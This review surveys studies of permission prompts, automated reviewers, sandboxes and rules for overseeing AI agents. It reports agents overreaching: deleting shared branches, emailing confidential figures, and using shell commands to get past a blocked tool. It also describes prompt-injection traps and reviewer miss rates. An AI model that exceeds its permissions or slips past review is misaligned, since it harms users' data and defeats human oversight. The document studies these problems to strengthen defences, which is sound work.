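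Among developers who had heard of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70 per cent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who hadn't. The association remained after the researchers allowed for how often and how long people had used agents.

This doesn't mean that hearing about incidents makes people careless, because developers who know the risks may prefer to watch the agent work. Of all respondents, 57 per cent said they watched the agent and stepped in when needed. But only 34 per cent said they stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command, compared with 65 per cent who did so because it had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction. Like the records of interruptions in Claude Code, these answers suggest that watching an agent mostly serves to keep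 its work on track. Only 20 per cent of respondents said they logged or audited what their agents did.

### Deleted files and the prompts that came before

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Most of the reports came from GitHub. Of the 290, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 described an attack shown to work, and 83 described weaknesses without a demonstrated effect. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label all 290, and reviewed its work.

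They counted a failure of user review as a cause in 105 reports. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, which some users call "YOLO (you only live once) mode". In 31, the prompt hadn't given the user enough information to judge the action. At least six reports involved both problems. Mistakes by the model contributed to the problems in 168 reports, and failures in the software that carries out its commands contributed in 218, so in many cases the user was only one of several safeguards that failed.

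Zhong and colleagues conclude that too many uninformative prompts drive people to allow everything. The reports show that both problems occur, and the explanation fits what developers said in interviews. But a count of reports can't establish how often bad prompts led someone to turn on automatic approval.

Nobody can calculate a catch rate from the reports either, because when someone refuses a dangerous command, there is no damage and usually nothing to report. The share of reports that involve automatic approval (28 per cent) is close to the share of Claude Code sessions that start without prompts (25 per cent), but this doesn't show that the prompts make almost no difference. The reports cover 13 products over two years, and nobody knows how often the users of those products approved actions automatically.

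Paying closer attention can't solve the problem of the 31 uninformative prompts. One report concerned a request to run "python3 setup.py", a common way to install software, which looks routine but runs whatever code the setup file contains. In another example from Zhong and colleagues, an agent builds a project that includes a malicious component written by an outsider. The prompt shows an ordinary build command, and the component then copies the user's login key. A developer could read either prompt in full and still have no reason to refuse.

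The danger was clear from the text of the commands in Anthropic's experiment. This made the testers' job easier than developers' often is, though the low stakes gave the testers less reason to do it well. Willison describes a similar trap, in which instructions for testing software tell the agent to fetch files with a tool that secretly sends out the user's data. He doubts that any version of auto mode could protect against it.

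A refusal may not stop the harm either. Zhong and colleagues found 77 reports in which unrestricted access to the command line let the agent bypass a limit on its built-in tools. For example, an agent that couldn't delete a file with its built-in tool could run a delete command instead. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a developer who had refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex eventually stopped asking but kept working, and the developer couldn't tell whether its new approach respected those refusals.

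When someone blocks an action, agents often try a different one, which is often harmless. Salerno and colleagues therefore suggest letting people rule out a whole approach as well as a single action. A developer could then tell an agent not to attempt anything that requires a password. Today, they might refuse access to one password file and then have to recognise the agent's next attempt.

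## Ordinary users: approving each action, setting rules in advance or having answers predicted

People outside the software industry mostly deal with purchases, messages and deletions, which are easier to understand than typed commands. In August 2026, Yan tested how well these users could keep an AI agent to its task, and whether letting them set rules in advance helped. The 113 participants blocked a good deal of overreach, but those who wrote their own rules blocked the least.

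### A simulated day with an agent

Yan recruited American adults through a research panel and excluded anyone who worked in software. Each participant supervised the same scripted agent through an imaginary day in which it tidied an inbox and calendar, got them to the airport and finished their trip plans. The day's tasks required 11 of the agent's 18 actions, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as trying to read the user's bank transactions to help with budgeting when nobody had asked it to. No outsider attacked the agent, so the study didn't test prompt injection.

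Participants used one of three designs:

- With per-action approval, 34 people allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- With model review, 44 people answered prompts for ten actions. A language model had already judged that the other eight could run automatically.
- With standing rules, 35 people first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. "Ask" meant a prompt when the action came up.

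Michael and Roesner found that many agent systems offer a choice between constant prompts and an automated review that users can't inspect. Standing rules are meant to provide an alternative, and in Yan's study they did reduce the number of prompts.

| | Per-action approval | Model review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
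| Time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds, including setting the rules |

After statistical adjustment, people with standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people with per-action approval (95 per cent confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than people with model review, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. They took less time than people with per-action approval, but that difference could also be due to chance.

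The figure for model review reflects the participants' decisions more than the model's, because the model sent all seven overreach actions to the participants, who approved nearly half of them. If the model had instead blocked every uncertain case, it would have stopped all the overreach, but also three actions the user wanted, including the ride to the airport.

### Why people's own rules blocked less

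Participants mostly used the rules to postpone their decisions. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Sixteen of the 35 participants chose "ask" for all four kinds of action.

The 35 participants faced 245 overreach actions in total. Their "never" rules blocked 31 and their "allow" rules let 15 through. The "ask" rules turned the remaining 199 into prompts, and participants approved 133 of these, or 66.8 per cent. Those approvals accounted for about 90 per cent of the overreach actions that went ahead.

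Choosing "ask" was usually sensible, because most of the categories mixed wanted and unwanted actions.

| Kind of action | Required by the tasks | Overreach |
|---|---|---|
| Spending money | 1 | 2 |
| Sending or publishing | 3 | 2 |
| Deleting | 2 | 1 |
| Accessing private information | 0 | 2 |
| None of the four | 5 | 0 |

Someone who chose "never" for every rule would have blocked all seven overreach actions but also six of the 11 required ones. Only the rule for private information could have blocked overreach without also blocking required actions, and participants couldn't know that when they set it. Even for that rule, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask".

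That explains why the rules decided so few cases, but not why people approved so much of what they were then asked about. Participants with per-action approval allowed only 40.3 per cent of the same seven actions, and those with model review allowed 46.1 per cent. Part of the difference may arise because people who had chosen "never" for private information weren't asked about it, which left a more permissive group to answer the prompts. But this can't explain why a smaller share of overreach was blocked overall, because that figure includes everyone and counts the automatic blocks.

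Permission fatigue doesn't explain it either, since people who approved each action saw the most prompts and blocked the most overreach. Fewer prompts alone can't be the cause, because people with model review saw about as few and still refused more. Yan's experiment can't show why. One guess is that people who have just set a rule feel they have dealt with the risk and treat the next prompt as a formality.

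Participants rated their sense of control highly in all three designs, so they had little reason to notice the difference.

### From calling the airport to posting in public

Approval varied a great deal from one action to another. The table gives the share of prompts that people approved for each overreach action.

| Overreach action | Per-action approval | Model review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
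| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |

Overreach isn't always harmful. Few people would object to the call to the airport, which counted as overreach because the tasks didn't include it. If we leave the call out, people with per-action approval blocked about 68 per cent of the overreach instead of 60.

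People were most reluctant to announce their trip in public, which could embarrass them or alert burglars that the house was empty. Yet almost half of those who were prompted to approve the announcement under their own rules did so.

### What the experiment can support

The session took about 11 minutes, and nobody's money or messages were at risk. The three designs also differed in several ways, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of writing one's own rules. More specific rules might have worked better than these four.

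Recruitment is another reason for doubt, because Yan assigned only the first participants to the designs at random, then added more to the standing-rules group alone to bring it closer in size to the others. The result holds without the later recruits. Among the first 94 eligible participants, those with standing rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those with per-action approval, though only 16 of the 94 had used standing rules.

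The study is a single-author preprint. Yan registered the main outcomes and analyses before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick a favourable result afterwards, but the analysis of how people answered prompts under their own rules was exploratory.

### Ordinary users and developers

Yan's participants blocked about 60 per cent of overreach when they approved each action, whereas the testers in Anthropic's coding experiment refused 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands. This difference does not show that ordinary users are more careful than developers.

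Yan's participants only had to supervise the agent, and more than a third of its actions were overreach. The testers were busy with a coding task, and each saw one planted command in a whole session. Yan's prompts also gave the recipient, the amount or the data in ordinary language, while the testers had to understand a command. On the other hand, Anthropic chose clearly dangerous commands, and Yan counted some harmless actions as overreach. Participants in both experiments had nothing of their own at risk.

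The plain wording may well have helped, but to find out, researchers would have to show similar people the same actions in both forms.

Yan's data include the share of wanted actions that people approved, which Anthropic's article does not give. With per-action approval, participants approved 94.1 per cent of wanted actions and blocked 60 per cent of overreach, so they could often tell the two apart. The overall approval rate depends on how common overreach is, so the participants' rate of about 73 per cent does not by itself show that they were more cautious than Claude Code users, for whom Anthropic reports 97 per cent. If only one action in 100 had been overreach and people had behaved in the same way, they would have approved about 94 per cent of prompts.

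### Working out which rule covers a tool

In the experiment, Yan decided beforehand which rule covered each action. A real system has to work this out for every tool an agent finds. Yan therefore built a proxy that sits between the agent and an MCP server. A language model in the proxy reads a tool's name, description and list of inputs, and labels its consequences, such as spending or deleting. The proxy then applies the user's matching rule, or the strictest one if several match. If the model's confidence is low, the proxy prompts the user.

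Three people labelled 120 tools as a reference. Yan used 20 of these to refine the model's instructions and tested the model on the other 100. The model matched the human labels 90 per cent of the time for the main type of action and 69 per cent for the full set of action labels.

These errors matter most for "never" rules. When Yan simulated a "never" rule for each type of action, the proxy failed to stop 14 per cent of the tools that the rule should have covered and wrongly stopped 4 per cent of the others. Prompting the user in uncertain cases cut the misses to 11 per cent but caused more unnecessary prompts. The remaining mistakes occurred where the model was confident.

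The labels also weren't stable. When Yan had the model classify ten difficult tools ten times each, five received different action labels across runs. The proxy labels a whole tool and doesn't look at the values in a particular call, so it can't tell a routine use of a versatile tool from a dangerous one. Yan tested only honest descriptions and concludes that the method isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own. This unreliability is a serious weakness because a person who chooses "never" for deletions will probably stop watching for them.

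### Approvals with a boundary

A rule about "spending money" is too broad for the invoice errand. "Never" blocks the payment the person wants, "allow" lets the agent pay anyone, and "ask" still requires the person to answer a prompt. A useful rule would cover only payments to this supplier.

ConLeash, the system Li and colleagues built for MCP, makes narrower rules out of the user's answers. It describes each tool call by four properties: the source of its input, the destination of its output, the sensitivity of the data, and its effect, such as reading or writing. When the user chooses "Always Allow", ConLeash records a boundary in these four terms. A later call *c* runs without a prompt under an earlier boundary *b* only if all four of these hold:

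- source(*c*) ≤ source(*b*)
- destination(*c*) ≤ destination(*b*)
- sensitivity(*c*) ≤ sensitivity(*b*)
- effect(*c*) ≤ effect(*b*)

Here ≤ means "no broader than" or, for sensitivity, "no more sensitive than". If the call exceeds the boundary in any respect, ConLeash prompts the user again.

In Li and colleagues' price-search example, the user could allow the agent to search only the sales folder. The user would then see a new prompt when the agent later tried to search the home directory. A boundary can also specify a recipient, but it can't yet include a time limit such as "allow for today".

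ConLeash also lets users write prohibitions in their own words, such as "never send the w2 file to others" (a W-2 is an American tax form). A language model translates the sentence into a formal rule, and conventional software enforces that rule even if the user later approves an action that would break it. If the agent compresses a sensitive file before trying to send it, ConLeash treats the compressed copy as sensitive too.

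A language model also produces the description of each call, so ConLeash can misjudge where a call falls. In recordings of 50 work sessions by six developers, it detected 278 of the 291 calls that went beyond an earlier approval. Ordinary "Always Allow" rules would have let all 291 through. Going beyond an approval isn't necessarily harmful, so these figures don't measure how well ConLeash detects dangerous actions.

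Li and colleagues also tried ConLeash on 16 people, most of whom used AI agents at least weekly. Each completed three tasks with ConLeash and three with an ordinary choice of "Allow", "Deny" or "Always Allow". In four of the six tasks, the agent went beyond what it was asked to do. In one of those four, it sent a project update to a company as requested, then tried to email confidential revenue figures to outside contractors.

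Participants chose "Always Allow" for 46.3 per cent of their decisions with ConLeash and 13.3 per cent with the ordinary prompt. They seemed more willing to give a lasting permission when it had limits. ConLeash could then allow 41.9 per cent of tool calls without asking again, and 15 of the 16 participants preferred it. It also correctly enforced 45 of the 48 prohibitions they wrote, failing only on vague ones such as "don't touch my photos".

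The trial measured how people gave permission, but the results don't include how often they refused when the agent went too far. This gap is important because ConLeash gives users another chance to object at the right moment, but people with standing rules in Yan's study had such chances too and approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about. One of the researchers moderated every session by video call, which may have made participants more attentive or kinder about the system.

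### Predicting the user's answer

*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explores whether software could answer some permission requests for the user. (This is not the team that surveyed developers.) The study covers only data sharing, such as giving a passport number to a travel tool, and not actions such as payments.

The researchers asked 205 Americans to train an imaginary personal assistant. Each participant read short scenarios in which the assistant needed data to carry out a request. For each item of data, they could answer "always share", "yes, but ask me next time", "no, but ask me next time" or "never share". A quarter of the permission questions included data that the task didn't need. To make participants cautious, the researchers first asked for their views on privacy, then warned in every permission question that the assistant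 might collect too much.

Answers depended heavily on the subject. On average, participants chose "always share" 55.6 per cent of the time for entertainment but 22.2 per cent for finance. Answers also varied within a subject. For travel, participants chose it 43.9 per cent of the time for a calendar but only 17.8 per cent for a cloud drive, which held documents such as passport scans. Older people gave lasting permission less often, and people familiar with AI gave it more often.

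People's decisions also depended on whether they believed the task needed the data. They refused to share an unnecessary item 62.5 per cent of the time when they recognised it as unnecessary, but shared it about 78 per cent of the time when they wrongly thought it was necessary. An agent can therefore obtain data it doesn't need if the request seems necessary.

Most people were fairly consistent, which makes it possible to predict their answers. About 85 per cent either allowed everything or refused everything for entertainment and smart home devices, compared with 32 to 44 per cent for shopping, finance and travel.

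The predictor gives a language model the user's earlier answers, along with details such as their age group and concern about privacy. It also uses collaborative filtering, the technique behind many film recommendations, to find people who gave similar answers and check how they responded to the same request.

| Earlier answers available | Correct predictions | Data marked "never share" that it would share |
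|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9% | 30.6% |
| From 1 to 4 requests | 77.7% | 25.4% |
| From 4 to 16 requests | 85.1% | 15.2% |

The predictor is much more accurate when it has a few of a person's earlier answers. But 69 per cent of the answers in the test data were "always share", so a program that shared everything would have been right more often than the predictor was without any history. Such a program would also have shared everything people wanted to withhold, so the last column is more informative than the overall accuracy. Even with the most history, the predictor would share about one in seven of the items people had marked "never share".

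Wu and colleagues could reach 94.4 per cent accuracy by using only the model's most confident predictions. Those covered 25.9 per cent of the requests, so users would still have to answer the rest themselves.

The test also left out the hardest cases, in which participants asked to decide again next time. These made up more than half of a participant's answers on average, but the researchers counted only "always" and "never" as correct answers to predict. In those cases, participants hadn't made a decision that software could learn, like the people who chose "ask" in Yan's study.

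The model's predictions were correct for only 59.1 per cent of requests for payment details, which an agent would need to pay a bill. The model mostly erred by withholding details that the person would have shared. Withholding is the safer mistake, but it would leave the bill unpaid or lead to another prompt.

### Do past approvals show preference or fatigue?

A predictor trained on past approvals uses them as evidence of what the person wants. If people click Allow to get rid of a prompt, the predictor may correctly predict that they will click Allow again, but that doesn't show that they agree to the action.

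Before the ConLeash trial, 13 of the 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only three said they read prompts carefully. Li and colleagues later described four situations in which an "Always Allow" had let an agent do something unintended. Most participants hadn't expected these outcomes, and their median concern rating was the highest on the scale. An approval is weak evidence of a person's preferences if they don't know what it covers.

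People may approve an action they earlier said they didn't want even when they aren't fatigued. Before the simulated day, Yan asked participants how they would want an agent to handle similar actions. Those who later set an "ask" rule were prompted in 56 cases about an action for which they had answered "never", and they approved it in 24. They are very unlikely to have been exhausted after so few minutes. Some may have changed their minds when they saw that the sum was small, and others may have clicked without much thought, but a record of clicks can't show which happened.

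Wu and colleagues' data probably reflect what people want better than ordinary clicks do, because their participants were thinking about privacy and had no task to get back to. An assistant in everyday use would learn from answers people gave while doing something else, so it could predict their answers just as accurately and still be a worse guide to what they want.

One way to separate the two is to ask people about their choices later, as Cao and colleagues did with some permission decisions on Android. If people regret many of the approvals they gave quickly, a system shouldn't learn from those. Yan suggests software that detects repeated approvals, such as for several messages to the same person, and proposes a narrow rule for the user to confirm. People could click through that proposal too, but they would at least see the rule before it took effect. With a predictor, they might discover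 what it had inferred only after the agent had shared something.

### Checking the work partway through

A prompt can also let the person check the agent's work so far. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (*When Should Users Check?*, 2025) studied when to schedule such checks. In their preliminary study of eight people, participants who found a wrong result at the end usually went through the agent's steps one by one from the beginning. They then told the agent what to fix and waited while it repeated the rest.

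The researchers turned this pattern into a model that chooses the checks with the lowest expected total time. In simplified form:

expected time = time to check + (chance that every step since the last check is right) × (time for the rest of the task) + (chance of an error) × (time to find and correct it, redo the steps and finish)

The full version calculates the last part separately for each step at which the first error could occur. Frequent checks add time when the agent is right but reduce the work to be repeated when it is wrong. In one five-step example, the first two steps each have a 70 per cent chance of being right and the others 85 or 90 per cent. The model schedules checks after the second and third steps but none between the last two.

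In the main experiment, 48 people supervised simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Intermediate checks cut the average task time from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5 per cent, and 39 people preferred them to a single check at the end. The checks shortened tasks by about 29 per cent when the agent went wrong early, but lengthened them by 4.5 per cent when it went wrong late. Each check was also quicker, because people had to consider only the most recent steps.

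The experiment's conditions favoured checking. The model was set up for an agent with only about a one-in-three chance of finishing a task without a mistake, and six of each person's seven trials contained an error. People who expect errors probably look harder for them than users of a reliable agent do, and the model would schedule fewer checks for a reliable agent. Participants were also looking for mistakes in work they had requested, and never had to refuse an action they hadn't requested.

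In the invoice errand, a model that minimises time might omit the most important check, just before the payment, because it includes the time needed to repeat a step but not the money lost. Zhou and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest that future systems could require a check before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems.

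## Automated review and containment in place of prompts

A framework can spare people most permission prompts in two ways. Automated review uses a model to decide whether each of the agent's actions may go ahead. Containment sets fixed limits on what the agent can reach, so individual actions need no review. Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code relies mainly on review. OpenAI's Codex contains the agent first and reviews only its requests to go beyond those limits.

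### What auto mode checks

In auto mode, Claude can read and search files, and edit those in the project folder, without review. Programmers normally keep a history of that folder that lets them undo changes. The user's narrow allow rules still apply, but auto mode suspends broad ones, such as a rule approving everything run with Python. A second model, called the classifier, reviews most other actions, including typed commands, web requests and calls to outside tools.

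According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the classifier receives the user's messages, most of the agent's actions and the project's standing instructions. Anthropic left out the agent's explanations so that the agent couldn't use them to get an action approved. It also left out the contents of files and web pages the agent has read, because prompt injections arrive in them. If a web page tells the agent to send the user's passwords to an unfamiliar address, the classifier doesn't receive the page, but it does receive the attempt to send the passwords, which nothing in the user's request supports.

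The missing context also means that if the agent tries to cancel a job by a number the user never mentioned, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked the number up or invented it. Anthropic tried giving the classifier everything, but that made it worse at recognising overreach. A version given only the agent's actions missed the least overreach, but it blocked things users had plainly asked for.

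The classifier first gives a quick yes or no, leaning towards blocking. If it would block the action, it reviews the same information again, reasoning before it answers, and the second answer is final. A separate check scans what the agent reads and warns the agent about text that looks like a prompt injection.

### What it blocks, and what happens next

Anthropic's documentation lists more than 40 kinds of action that auto mode blocks by default. Most involve destroying data, sending private information outside, weakening security or changing shared systems. In one case adapted from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a project). The agent set about deleting branches from the shared copy, although the user may have meant only those on their own computer. Auto mode would block that deletion.

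A user's request can lift many of these blocks, but only if it names the dangerous action. In Anthropic's example, "force-push this branch" authorises the agent to overwrite the project's shared history, but "clean up the repo" doesn't. Some blocks can't be lifted by a request. To send confidential code to an outside service, for example, users have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

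Users can also set limits in conversation, such as "don't push" (don't upload changes to the shared copy). The classifier looks for these limits in the conversation each time it checks an action, so a limit can be lost when Claude Code shortens a long session. A deny rule in the settings is more dependable because it applies before the classifier checks the action.

When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and usually looks for a safer method or asks the user. The user gets a notification and can allow Claude to retry. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code returns to manual approval. If the user approves the action in the next prompt, auto mode resumes.

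The return to manual approval stops an agent that keeps attempting something the classifier blocks. But the user takes over after a run of refusals that may all have been mistakes, and an impatient user could approve the next action mainly to get auto mode back.

### How auto mode became the default

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced auto mode in March 2026 as a preview for Team customers. On 14 August, Anthropic made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. On 22 October, it announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on those plans the following week.

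According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by 12 November interactive Claude Code sessions started in auto mode on every plan. Sessions launched by scripts or run under Anthropic's configuration for American health-privacy rules still started in manual mode. Users who had already chosen another default kept it, though Claude Code could ask them once whether they wanted to switch.

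Anthropic notes that the figures it published in August apply only to Claude Code. They don't show how often a similar check in another Claude app would miss an unwanted email or a payment to the wrong person.

### How Codex divides the work

Codex normally runs in a sandbox, where it can read files, edit those in chosen folders and run commands without network access. It has to ask for permission to do more. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a setting that sends these requests to a separate Codex agent instead of the user.

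In an example of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, the sandbox allowed 9,280 without review. The other 720 would have interrupted the user under manual approval, but auto-review approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found a safer method in four of the seven denied cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three, so the user saw three prompts instead of 720.

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's auto-review |
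|---|---|---|
| Actions it reviews | Most actions other than reading, searching and editing in the project | Requests to go beyond the sandbox, and some tool calls that need approval |
| What the reviewer sees | The user's messages, the agent's actions and the project's instructions | The user's messages, the agent's actions and visible updates, and what its tools returned |
| When repeated refusals stop it | After three in a row or 20 in a session, when manual approval returns | After three in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews, when the agent's turn ends |
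| Starting setting | On for interactive sessions in November 2026 | Off in early summer 2026 |

Codex's reviewer has more context, which should help it trace where a job number came from. But a prompt injection in a file can reach the reviewer as well as the agent. Codex also depends more on its sandbox, because auto-review doesn't cover what the agent does inside it. If the sandbox includes a folder with the only copy of some important files, the agent can delete them without review.

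According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a user can approve one retry of a denied action. The retry goes through auto-review again, and the reviewer can still refuse it if OpenAI's or the employer's policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

### How often the reviewers are wrong

Anthropic tested auto mode itself and then had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attack it for two weeks. Anthropic strengthened the classifier against the successful attacks, and Apollo tested it again, partly with attacks Anthropic had never seen. The table also includes OpenAI's tests of Codex, with the published catch rates converted to miss rates.

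| Source and date | What the reviewer faced | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 10,000 actions from employees' sessions | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 52 real cases of overreach | Missed 17% |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Missed 5.7% |
| Apollo Research, reported by Anthropic in August 2026 | Artificial attacks in coding sessions | Missed 12% before the changes and 7% after |
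| Trębacz and colleagues, April 2026 | Artificial cases of overreach by Codex | Missed 9.7% |
| Trębacz and colleagues, April 2026 | Artificial prompt injections against Codex | Missed 0.7% |

These figures can't be compared between the two products, because Anthropic and OpenAI used different cases. The 17 per cent figure is the most relevant to everyday use because it comes from real overreach, but with only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. Anthropic has also replaced the model behind the classifier since March.

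In Anthropic's March figures, adding the second step reduced false alarms but let more overreach through. The quick first step alone missed 6.6 per cent of overreach and blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless actions. If ten of every 10,000 actions were dangerous, it would miss fewer than one of the ten and wrongly block about 850 harmless actions. With both steps, auto mode would miss about two dangerous actions and wrongly block about 40 harmless ones. Roughly five of every six blocks would still be false alarms, so it makes sense to send blocked actions back to the agent before interrupting the user.

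Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, and only 0.09 per cent succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no permission checks. The models therefore provided nearly all the protection, and the test showed little about how much auto mode adds. It showed more about auto-review in Codex, since 5.83 per cent of the attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with it and 19.03 per cent without it.

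Independent researchers have reported less favourable results. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports harm in 14.8 to 21.2 per cent of one benchmark's tasks with six existing approval systems, including auto mode running a substitute classifier model.

### Why 2.4 and 6.3 per cent are hard to compare

Anthropic also looked for harm in real use. It had a model review sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share data, and score how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode.

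Most users could choose which mode to use, so the two groups of sessions may have differed in ways that randomisation would probably have evened out. For example, someone working on a live database may have kept manual approval because the work was dangerous, which would make manual approval look worse than it is.

The flagging could also distort the comparison. Suppose people ran the same number of sessions in each mode, and 63 sessions in each mode did serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the harmful shares of flagged sessions would be 6.3 and 2.4 per cent, even though serious harm was equally common in both modes. Anthropic's article doesn't give the number of flagged sessions for either mode.

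The grading is also uncertain because the model had to judge what each user had explicitly asked for. If its mistakes differed between the two modes, they could account for part of the gap. People could check a sample of sessions without knowing which mode each had used, though that wouldn't solve the problems of choice and flagging.

Some biases may make auto mode look more dangerous than it is. It lets Claude work longer without stopping, so each session may give Claude more opportunities to do harm. The comparison is still a reason to doubt that auto mode is much more dangerous than manual approval, but it can't show that auto mode cuts serious harm by more than half.

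### Sandboxes and fixed permissions

A sandbox limits what an agent can do, without any judgment about what the user wanted. An agent with access to one folder and no network can't upload the user's files, whether it has misunderstood the task or obeyed a prompt injection. Windows' agent workspace applies the same idea by giving the agent a separate account.

Fixed barriers also aren't subject to permission fatigue. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested coding agents with a gate that rejected certain requests. The gate refused requests in 5 of 90 steps, and in one run it refused the same agent seven times. A person might have given in by then. The study is small, though, and all of its formal comparisons were inconclusive.

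But someone has to set the limits and keep adjusting them. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance", because each new capability needs configuring and any task that requires the network breaks the isolation. Trębacz and colleagues found that tight limits could backfire at OpenAI, where frustrated users switched to a mode with no sandbox or wrote rules that let Codex run almost anything outside the sandbox.

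Claude Code can combine a sandbox with review. Sandboxed commands have no network access by default. If a command needs a website, Claude names the site, the classifier reviews it along with the command, and the sandbox opens access to that site for that command only. The classifier can still make a bad decision, but the sandbox limits its effects.

*AC4A* offers finer control over apps. Each permission pairs a resource with an action, such as reading the calendar for 15 October 2026. When an agent makes a call, *AC4A* works out which permissions the call needs and subtracts those the user has granted:

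remaining = needed − granted

*AC4A* allows a call only if the agent's permissions cover every action the call requires. For instance, an agent that has to find room for a meeting may decide to delete an existing event. If it has permission to read the calendar and create events but not to change them, the deletion fails, regardless of the agent's intent.

The app's developers have to describe its resources, work out which ones each call uses and supply the function that does the subtraction. The user then has to grant the right permissions. Even correct limits can let some information through. For example, an agent that can read only this week's calendar may see that a meeting repeats weekly, and so learn about next week.

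Simple rules also can't express much of what people want to forbid. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compares developers' written security instructions for Claude Code with its built-in controls. An automated count found a matching control for 16.6 per cent of the instructions, and checks by human annotators suggest the true share is much lower. "Never commit secrets", for example, depends on what a file contains, while permission rules match things like commands, file paths and website addresses. A classifier can at least try to apply such an instruction.

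Wu and colleagues combine containment and review in a system called Caper, which runs each command in a sandbox. A model examines what the command did, then Caper either keeps the changes or restores the earlier state. In the developers' own tests, harm occurred in 6.7 per cent of benchmark tasks. Caper can't reverse anything that has left the computer, such as a payment, so it blocks outgoing network access.

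### Rules that follow the information

Access limits control what an agent can open. Information-flow rules also control where the agent may send what it has read. In the systems that Michael and Roesner describe, data and tools carry labels such as "public" and "private". Public data can go to a private tool, but private data can't go to a public one. If public counts as 0 and private as 1, the rule is:

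secrecy of the data ≤ secrecy of the destination

For the invoice errand, the mailbox and the bank would both be private. The agent could move details from the mailbox to the bank but couldn't post them on a public website, even if it encountered hidden instructions to do so.

Like the limits on Windows, this rule wouldn't stop the agent from paying a criminal through the same bank. A second set of labels could prevent the agent from using outsiders' text to choose a payee, but that would also stop it from paying the real supplier's invoice. One solution would be to let the agent pay only suppliers whose details the person had already saved at the bank, though the person would then have to add each new supplier.

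Such systems need accurate labels. Michael and Roesner found that users could often label their own requests but not outside data or tools. The PRUDENTIA system prompts users to override its default rules for each request, which brings back much of the interruption. CaMeL divides the work between separate models, but systems of this type do not adapt easily during a task.

### What 21 proposals and five products offered

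Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 systems that let individual users influence an agent's permissions. Twelve tried to reduce the user's effort, 11 used rules with a precise formal meaning, and 12 enforced their rules predictably.

No system fully combined all three. Of the 12 that reduced effort, five also had predictable enforcement and two had formal rules, but none had both. Writing "don't share my tax documents" takes little effort, but software has to interpret the sentence. A formal rule leaves less room for error but takes more effort to write. Michael and Roesner still think a system could combine all three, because several already combine two.

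Only six of the proposals clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, and two of those allowed it only between sessions. Another two updated their rules based on the user's choices but gave the user no way to prevent or reverse the updates.

The researchers then tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in late May and early June 2026. Four often relied on frequent prompts. When the products didn't ask the user, they tended to offer little explanation or control. ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser. It opened Gmail without asking, although ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode required permission. Codex had a clear switch for auto-review, but it covered every tool in the session.

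At least three times in June and July, Michael and Roesner reproduced the Claude chatbot's approval of an email draft under "Needs approval". They reported it to Anthropic on 2 July.

Old Claude Cowork sessions kept their folder access, contradicting the wording of the app's permission prompt. As far as the researchers could tell, users could permanently end that access only through the operating system, if it offered suitable controls, or by uninstalling the app. Michael and Roesner also cite Zhang and Wang's survey of 18 web agents, which found missing or deceptive options for revoking access. These products change quickly, so some of the faults may no longer exist.

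### Who makes the decision

The best argument for automated review is that it replaces a check many people weren't doing. Auto mode caught far more of the planted dangerous commands than Anthropic's testers did, and many Claude Code users had already turned their prompts off. For those users, a reviewer that misses 17 per cent of overreach is much better than none. If auto mode handles the routine cases, people can also give more attention to the few they want to decide themselves.

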